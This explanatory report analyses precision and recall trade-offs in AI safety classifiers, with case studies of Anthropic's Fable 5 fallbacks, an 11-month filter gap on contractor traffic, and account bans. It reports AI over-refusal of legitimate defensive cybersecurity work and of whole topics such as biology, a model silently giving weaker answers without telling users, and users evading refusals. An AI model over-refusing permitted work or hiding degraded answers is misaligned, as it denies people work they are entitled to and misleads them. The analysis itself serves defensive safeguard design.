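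Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a large gap of this kind. Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic considers.

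The cause was a single flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging. Nothing recorded flagged exchanges or sent them for review, so account-level review lacked the evidence it needed. The classifiers' recall on other traffic made no difference here, though the model's own refusals presumably still worked.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms in those months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*, a manual review of those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have both harmless and harmful uses.

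This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 had high recall on this traffic, because the 62 would not include any dangerous conversation it missed. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely, and raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi (2026) agrees that this is the right worry, and suggests that when people claim to have got around the classifiers, there is a good chance their traffic never went through them.

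In a separate incident in April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling firm obtained a key that gave them access to an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, until someone outside Anthropic reported it. In this case Anthropic had logs to review, so it could check what the contractors had done without first reconstructing which exchanges a filter would have flagged.

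A developer can look for gaps by comparing the number of exchanges each platform handles with the number its filters score. A lack of flags is also a warning sign. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its production cascade, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,000 refusals. The rate for contractors could be quite different, but zero flags over eleven months should have looked suspicious. Sending test items known to be harmful through every platform would expose a gap even sooner.

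Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Causes that defeat several layers at once

The internal flag is a common cause, a single fault that makes several layers fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) study how much failures overlap among alignment techniques, the methods developers use to keep AI systems from causing harm. They check seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail.

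A simple model shows how much a rare common cause matters. Suppose five layers each miss 30% of harmful requests. If they were independent, 0.3⁵ of those requests would succeed, or about 0.24%. Now suppose that for 1% of harmful requests a common cause makes every layer fail, and that the layers are independent for the rest. The share that succeeds is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 1.2%

This combined miss rate is five times as high. Adding more layers with the same weakness could never bring it below 1%, and neither could lowering each layer's miss rate on the other requests. Removing the shared weakness would bring it back to 0.24%.

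Common causes can enter a layered defence in several ways:

| Common cause | Layers it could affect | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| One written definition of harm that leaves something out | Training data, request and answer filters, model's refusals | Have people label a sample using a separately written policy |
| The same training examples for several filters | Request and answer filters | Test on examples from another source |
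| The same base model for the filters and the protected model | Request and answer filters, model's refusals | Add a filter of a different kind, and count shared misses |
| A subject or language that is rare in all the training data | Any layer that relies on a language model | Measure recall separately for each subject and language |
| One setting that controls several safeguards | Request and answer filters, account-level review | Send test items through every route to the model |

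Measured correlations between filters' errors can miss these causes. If no test item involves the subject that all the filters overlook, the filters may appear nearly independent. No test set could have revealed Anthropic's internal flag, because the fault was in how the traffic reached the model. Dung and Mai list the ways each safeguard could fail, which can identify a common cause before anyone has data on it, but only if someone thinks to include it.

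Common causes also affect measurement, as the auto-tuning study shows. If the judge and the filter share a base model or training examples, the system can look better simply because the two agree.

### People who adapt to the filters

A system's average recall depends on which harmful requests people send. Suppose there are ten equally common types of harmful request, and the system catches 99% of requests of nine types and 40% of the tenth. Its average recall is 93%. Recall will be only 40% against someone who keeps trying and finds the weak type, and if others learn of it and use it, the average will fall even though the system hasn't changed. Cognetti and Krishnamachari cite earlier work showing that systems with several stages of safeguards remain vulnerable to people who adapt to them. Their own test, like most, uses a fixed set of prompts.

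Repeated attempts raise the chance of success even without a weak type. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Account-level review can reduce this chance. For example, if the developer suspends an account after three blocked requests, the chance of a success before suspension is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. This benefit disappears if the person can easily open another account. It is also small for the weak type, where the chance of a success before suspension would still be 94%.

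Counting flags can penalise people who use a service heavily. With filter B's false positive rate of 0.2%, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has about a 0.1% chance of collecting three flags, but one who sends 1,000 has a 32% chance. Specialists whose ordinary work resembles the content the filter is meant to catch would reach three flags sooner. Before suspending an account, reviewers should consider how many requests the user has sent and what the flagged ones were about.

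Mistakes at this level are also more serious, because the user loses the whole account. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports about 52,000 appeals against bans and about 1,700 successful appeals from July to December 2025. This success rate of about 3% isn't a false positive rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and reviewers make mistakes too.

A user's intent can remain unclear even with a long record of activity. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic's five published case studies involved working scientists who had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose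 of their research. Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm. Precision and recall are not well defined for such cases until someone decides what to count as harmful.

For individual requests, a developer can report recall separately for each type of harm and focus most on the lowest figure. That figure is usually too low because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If ten types all have a true recall of 90% and the developer tests 20 examples of each, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 80%. The developer therefore needs to test the worst-scoring type again on a fresh sample to see whether the weakness is real. Fixed samples still can't show what a determined person would find, so the developer also needs red-teamers who can change their approach as they learn how the system responds.

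## When to favour recall and when to favour precision

A developer who cannot have both high recall and high precision has to decide whether misses or wrong flags do more damage. The answer can differ between filters on the same service. A missed request for help with a weapon may lead to irreversible harm, while a missed insult rarely does. A wrong flag that only adds a line to a log does very little harm, but one that closes an account may make someone lose weeks of work.

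### What a flag sets off

| Response to a flag | What a wrong flag costs | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Storage and some loss of privacy | The user |
| Human review | A few minutes' work, and a stranger reads the exchange | The developer and the user |
| Weaker model | A poorer answer | The user |
| Refusal | No answer | The user |
| Account ban | Loss of the whole service, at least until an appeal succeeds | The user, and perhaps an employer |

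One service may use several of these responses. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains what happens on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a classifier flags a risky cybersecurity request, the system by default sends it to a less capable model and tells the user. If someone tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the request outright. Customers who connect their own software to the models get no answer to a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback.

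The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so users can trigger a fallback with text they didn't write. They may also pay for a false positive, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model produces any output. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

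Wrong flags mostly harm users, while misses may mostly harm people who have never used the service. Users also complain quickly about wrong flags, but the harm from a miss may be rare, delayed and hard to trace. A developer who adjusts thresholds only in response to feedback will therefore probably drift towards precision, even where recall matters more.

### From two costs to a threshold

A developer can work through the decision in this order:

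1. Decide what the flag will trigger.
2. Estimate the cost of a wrong flag, including the cost to the user.
3. Estimate how much harm a correct flag prevents. This is less than the full cost of a miss if the user can get the same help elsewhere or if another safeguard would have stopped the request.
4. Derive a threshold from the two costs. If nobody can put a price on the harm, set a limit on false positives instead and measure the recall that remains.
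5. Check that reviewers can handle the resulting number of flags.
6. Use F-beta to compare filters only if its exchange rate between catches and false alarms is close to the ratio of the two costs.

The likelihood ratio needed to justify a flag also depends on prevalence. If a correct flag prevents 100 times as much harm as a wrong one causes, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 10 when one item in 1,000 is harmful, but about 100 when one in 10,000 is. If the harm prevented and caused by flags stays the same, flagging requires stronger evidence as harmful items become rarer, which lowers recall.

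### A flag that sends an exchange to a reviewer

Suppose the invented service holds each flagged exchange until a reviewer has read it. A review costs $2, which covers the reviewer's time and the user's wait. A harmful exchange that gets through costs $500, and reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful exchanges they read.

Reviewing an exchange with a calibrated score of s costs $2 and prevents an average of s × 0.9 × $500 of harm, so it is worthwhile when s is above 2/450, or about 0.4%. This threshold differs slightly from the one given by the usual cost formula because correct flags need a review too. The next table compares filters A, B and C on the million exchanges.

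| Filter | Exchanges reviewed | Cost of reviews | Harmful exchanges that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| A, keyword list | 50,900 | $102,000 | 145 | $174,000 |
| B, classifier | 2,848 | $6,000 | 235 | $123,000 |
| C, probe | about 1,200 | $2,000 | 370 | $187,000 |

B has the lowest total cost of the three filters, although 70% of its flags are wrong. C has the best precision but the highest total cost, because a miss in this example costs as much as 250 unnecessary reviews. If the filters' errors were independent, flagging an exchange when at least two of the three filters flag it would cost only about $80,000.

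Now suppose that reviewers can read only 2,000 of B's 2,848 flagged exchanges. They should read the ones with the highest scores. With the number of reviews fixed, precision and recall rise together, so the developer no longer has to choose between them. But the developer also sets the limit on reviews. If the highest-scoring exchanges that nobody reads have a 2% chance of being harmful, each extra review would cost $2 and prevent $9 of harm on average, so the developer should hire more reviewers.

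F-beta would be a poor guide here at the usual values of β. One extra catch is worth about 224 extra false alarms, and β would have to be about 14 for F-beta to apply that rate to B. With β = 2, the rate is only about 7 extra false alarms per extra catch.

### A flag that closes an account

When the filter is used to ban accounts, the developer has to count accounts instead of exchanges. Suppose the million exchanges in a month come from 50,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to people trying to do harm. A filter flags 30 of those 50 and also flags 50 of the 49,950 harmless accounts. Its false positive rate is only 0.1%, but its precision is 37.5%.

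A wrong ban costs the user $2,000. A harmful account that stays open does $5,000 of damage, but 60% of the people who lose an account open another, so a correct ban prevents only $2,000. Because the two amounts are equal, the developer should close an account only if it is more likely than not to be harmful. This 50% threshold is more than 100 times the threshold for sending an exchange to a reviewer.

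Closing every flagged account automatically would therefore do more harm than good. Having someone check each account first would reverse that, even at $60 per check. In the table, reviewers are assumed to confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly uphold 4% of the wrong ones.

| Policy | Harmful accounts closed | Harmless accounts closed | Harm prevented | Cost of wrong bans | Cost of checks | Net benefit |
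|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ban | 30 | 50 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $0 | −$40,000 |
| Ban after a check | 27 | 2 | $54,000 | $4,000 | $4,800 | $45,200 |

The automatic policy would be better only if each correct ban prevented more than about $30,000 of harm. Even then, the developer could suspend the account for a day while someone checked it, which would stop the damage and hurt a harmless user much less than a ban would.

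No value of β makes F-beta suitable for choosing the ban threshold. One extra correct ban justifies at most one extra wrong ban. But the filter currently makes five wrong bans for every three correct ones, so even with β = 0, when F-beta equals precision, adding three wrong bans for every two correct ones would improve the score.

The developer should also set the limit on wrong bans over a longer period. If the filter runs every month and its errors are independent from month to month, a monthly false positive rate of 0.1% becomes 1.2% over a year, or about 600 harmless accounts.

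Intermediate responses are also possible. Anthropic closed accounts in the biology cases from its September 2026 threat report because the users had combined sensitive research with concealment, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Leong (2026) adds in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models.

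Two signs of misuse together can lift a case above a high threshold. Suppose one account in 10,000 is harmful, sensitive research multiplies the odds of harm by 100, and concealment multiplies them by 200. Sensitive research alone gives a probability of about 1%, which might justify a check or a weaker model. If the two signs are independent, both together give about 67%.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that strongly favoured recall. The system card describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted users, and Fable 5 was for everyone, with additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities.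 When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5 it blocked almost all biology, because models had become better at real scientific work and it was concerned about well-resourced people seeking help with dangerous research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that such people can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

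A cost calculation can justify blocking a whole topic, but only with some large assumptions. Suppose an attack would cause $100 billion of damage, and each miss (a harmful request the model answers) raises the chance of an attack by one in ten million. Each miss then costs $10,000 on average. If one biology question in 5,000 is harmful, the expected harm from answering a biology question is $2. Sending it to a weaker model might cost the user $1, so diverting every biology question would be cheaper than answering them all. If each miss raised the chance of an attack by only one in a billion, the expected harm would be 2 cents per question, and diverting them all would be hard to defend.

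Nobody has the data to choose between those two probabilities. *Review of the CB risk determination* similarly finds that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk for the later Mythos 5.1 relies largely on subjective evidence, and that Anthropic has not disclosed any independent evaluation of this risk.

#### How often the filters intervened

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This is not a rate per query, although thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes it as about 5% of a user's queries. If every session had ten queries and 5% of sessions had at least one flag, the rate per query could be anywhere from 0.5% (one flag in each affected session) to 5% (ten flags in each). Anthropic's session figure also isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that its production cascade would have refused, because one counts sessions and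 the other queries, and because Fable 5's filters covered far more subjects.

Outside tests show that the flags were unevenly distributed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collects results from organisations that test models. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a smaller test with 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark.

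| Source of the figure | Unit | Share that the safeguards blocked or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all topics at launch | Session | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Test task | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Test task | about 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity only, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Question | nearly 100% |
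| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Exam question | 36% |

The 36% block rate depends on the mix of subjects. All 43 blocked questions were among the 60 on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology. The classifiers blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's added safeguards.

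In that test, the classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but only 11 of the 15 on virology, which is closer to their apparent target. With so few questions, the difference could be chance. But even at the lower rate, a biology student would have had a very different experience of the service from an economics student. A filter that blocks nearly every biology question can still average under 5% of sessions, as long as few sessions involve biology.

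The harm from a wrong flag also depended on the software. In the same test, a block in one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, appeared as an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. A single error of this kind could stop a long automated job. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when each block counted as a failure. The fallback therefore avoided most of the loss a user would face from refusals, at least on questions that the older model could answer.

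#### Complaints and changes

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions. Fortune (2026) reports that the strongest criticism concerned requests about cutting-edge AI development, for which Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers without telling the user.

A false positive does much more harm when the flag is hidden. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it. Hidden flags also hurt the developer, because users can't report false positives they don't know about. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's help page describes a visible fallback for requests of this kind.

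On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results would now usually go through. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that professional biology researchers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

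In its August post, Anthropic does not give a miss rate from before or after the change. It says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research (research with both beneficial and harmful applications). Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier got better at separating harmless questions from harmful ones or just became more permissive.

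Whether the update was worthwhile could depend on the missing figure. Suppose the old classifier diverted 10,000 biology questions and the new one diverted 1,500 of them. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, one extra miss would outweigh the 8,500 fallbacks avoided. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the update would be worthwhile as long as it caused fewer than 85 extra misses.

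The launch post gives more evidence on cybersecurity misses, but it doesn't give a miss rate for the classifiers alone. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests the partner sent, even those that used known ways around safeguards. Anthropic does not say how many requests the partner tried, so we can't calculate an upper limit on the miss rate from this result. The post has no comparable result for biology.

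Later versions continued the move towards precision, but unevenly. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. The safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two categories, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but again gives no miss rate to support this.

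These reductions do not apply to the 5% figure from the launch, which counts sessions with at least one fallback. A session with ten fallbacks in June and two in August would have 80% fewer fallbacks, but it would still count as one session.

### Refusals during a cyber defence exercise

Wrong refusals in cybersecurity can lead to the same damage as misses, because a defender who gets no help may fail to stop an attack. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 interactions between language models and students. The students were defending live computer systems against professional attackers in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition.

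The study measured refusals by the models themselves, not decisions by a separate filter. All the requests were legitimate, so the refusal rate is also a false positive rate.

| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All interactions | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system more resistant to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
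| Log analysis | 0% |

Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". Defenders use these words because they have to discuss what attackers are doing. The words may not have caused every extra refusal, since requests that contain them also tend to concern different tasks. But log analysis, which seldom needs such words, had no refusals.

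Saying that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. When the researchers rewrote previously refused requests without their statements of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. (The starting rate was presumably below 100% because the same request can get a different response on another run.) Campbell suggests that the models treated a claim of permission as a sign that the task was dangerous. Such a claim is weak evidence anyway, because an attacker can make it too.

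The study supports the view that wrong refusals fall heavily on important defensive work. It doesn't show how many harmful requests the same models would have refused, or whether the refusals caused any team to lose control of a system. The 12.2% figure also comes from a competition in which nearly everyone was asking about attacks, so it would be far too high for ordinary traffic.

### How many wrong flags misuse can justify

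The argument for accepting many wrong flags is that the possible harm is large and permanent. A developer can restore an account or apologise for a refusal, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. The argument is stronger when flagged requests fall back to another model, because each wrong flag then does less harm.

thezvi adds that the realistic alternative to a Fable 5 that falls back 5% of the time was not one that did so 1% of the time. It was having no access to Fable 5, which would have meant using Opus for everything. This is a good reply to a user who occasionally lost access to the better model. It is less helpful to a biologist, for whom the fallback was nearly constant and the release brought little benefit. It also becomes weaker with time, because once the developer can build a more precise filter, a broad one is no longer the only way to release the model.

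The opposing argument is that filters mainly stop people who follow the rules. Campbell argues that attackers face no equivalent constraints, while defenders lose time when every minute matters. The study did not test attackers, and those who use the same model will also face its refusals, but attackers can choose other tools. Leong reports that in one of Anthropic's biology cases, a user tried to reach less restricted models after a refusal by using VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

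That case gives some support to both sides. The user was willing to look elsewhere, but Anthropic found out because an automated classifier had flagged a request about making a virus more transmissible. If the filter had not flagged ambiguous requests, Anthropic might have had nothing to investigate.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a correct flag prevents. If four in five people can get equally useful help from another source, a flag prevents only a fifth as much harm, and the developer should require about five times as much evidence before flagging. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious person capabilities that are not available anywhere else. If so, correct flags would prevent nearly all the harm, and a low threshold makes sense. The same reasoning favours precision for advice on hardening a server, because defenders urgently need it and anyone can find it in many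 places.

Ambiguous work makes both false positives and false negatives harder to avoid. Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. According to Leong, one of the suspicious projects in Anthropic's September report involved the automated design of toxic venom peptides. A filter that checks only one request from each project may be unable to distinguish them reliably at any threshold.

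### Verified access

A developer can reduce this conflict by verifying who is asking. Verified users probably include a smaller share of people with harmful aims, so the developer should require stronger evidence before the filter flags them.

Suppose one in 1,000 dual-use requests from the public is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 from verified researchers, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong flag. To justify refusal, a flag's likelihood ratio has to exceed about 10 for the public but about 1,000 for the researchers. Filter B's flags have a ratio of 425, so they would justify refusing a member of the public but not a verified researcher. Their precision would be 30% for the public and only 0.4% for the researchers.

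The harm from each kind of error may also differ between the groups. A wrong refusal interrupts a researcher's job, which raises the threshold further. But a malicious expert with a laboratory could do more with a missed answer than most people could. If a miss in the verified group were 1,000 times as bad as a wrong flag, the required ratio would fall to about 100, and B's flag would justify a refusal again. Verification alone therefore does not justify removing every filter.

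Several developers now offer access of this kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share a model but differ in their safeguards. The public can use Fable, while organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

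Anthropic also uses "account trust signals" when deciding how to treat requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. These could provide some of the benefit of verification without a formal application, because an account's history is also evidence about its user. But users may not know which signals count or how to correct a mistaken one.

Vetting has its own error rates. Suppose 10,000 people ask questions about virology, 10 of them with harmful aims, and the developer verifies 6,000 of the 10,000. If one of the 10 is verified, harmful users make up about one in 6,000 of the verified group, far more than one in 100,000. Stolen credentials could also let harmful users into the group.

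Verification also changes the makeup of the unverified group. If all 10 harmful users fail to get verified, their share rises from 0.1% of the original 10,000 people to 0.25% of the remaining 4,000. The developer then has reason to apply a stricter filter to this group, including students and independent researchers who can't qualify. Campbell's proposal to treat authorisation as a signal from the system, rather than as words in a prompt, would help the student defenders only if someone had verified their competition beforehand.

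The process also takes time. At the June launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks. In early September, IntuitionLabs still described the life-sciences programme as invite-only. By November, researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes discounted plans for research groups, but says that those in biology and chemistry will remain limited to Opus models for now. A delay of several months may be tolerable for a long research project, but access that late would be useless to a hospital facing a cyberattack today.

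Users also give up some privacy. From launch, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all business traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives. It said it would log all human access to the data and would not train models on it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private puzzles, still declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because the retention policy would have covered the puzzles.

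Anthropic plans to let customers store the data themselves while its automated checks run on it. Until that is available, some cybersecurity customers with existing zero-data-retention agreements can keep them when using Mythos 5.2. Their exchanges remain more private, but Anthropic would have less evidence to investigate a miss or correct a wrong flag.
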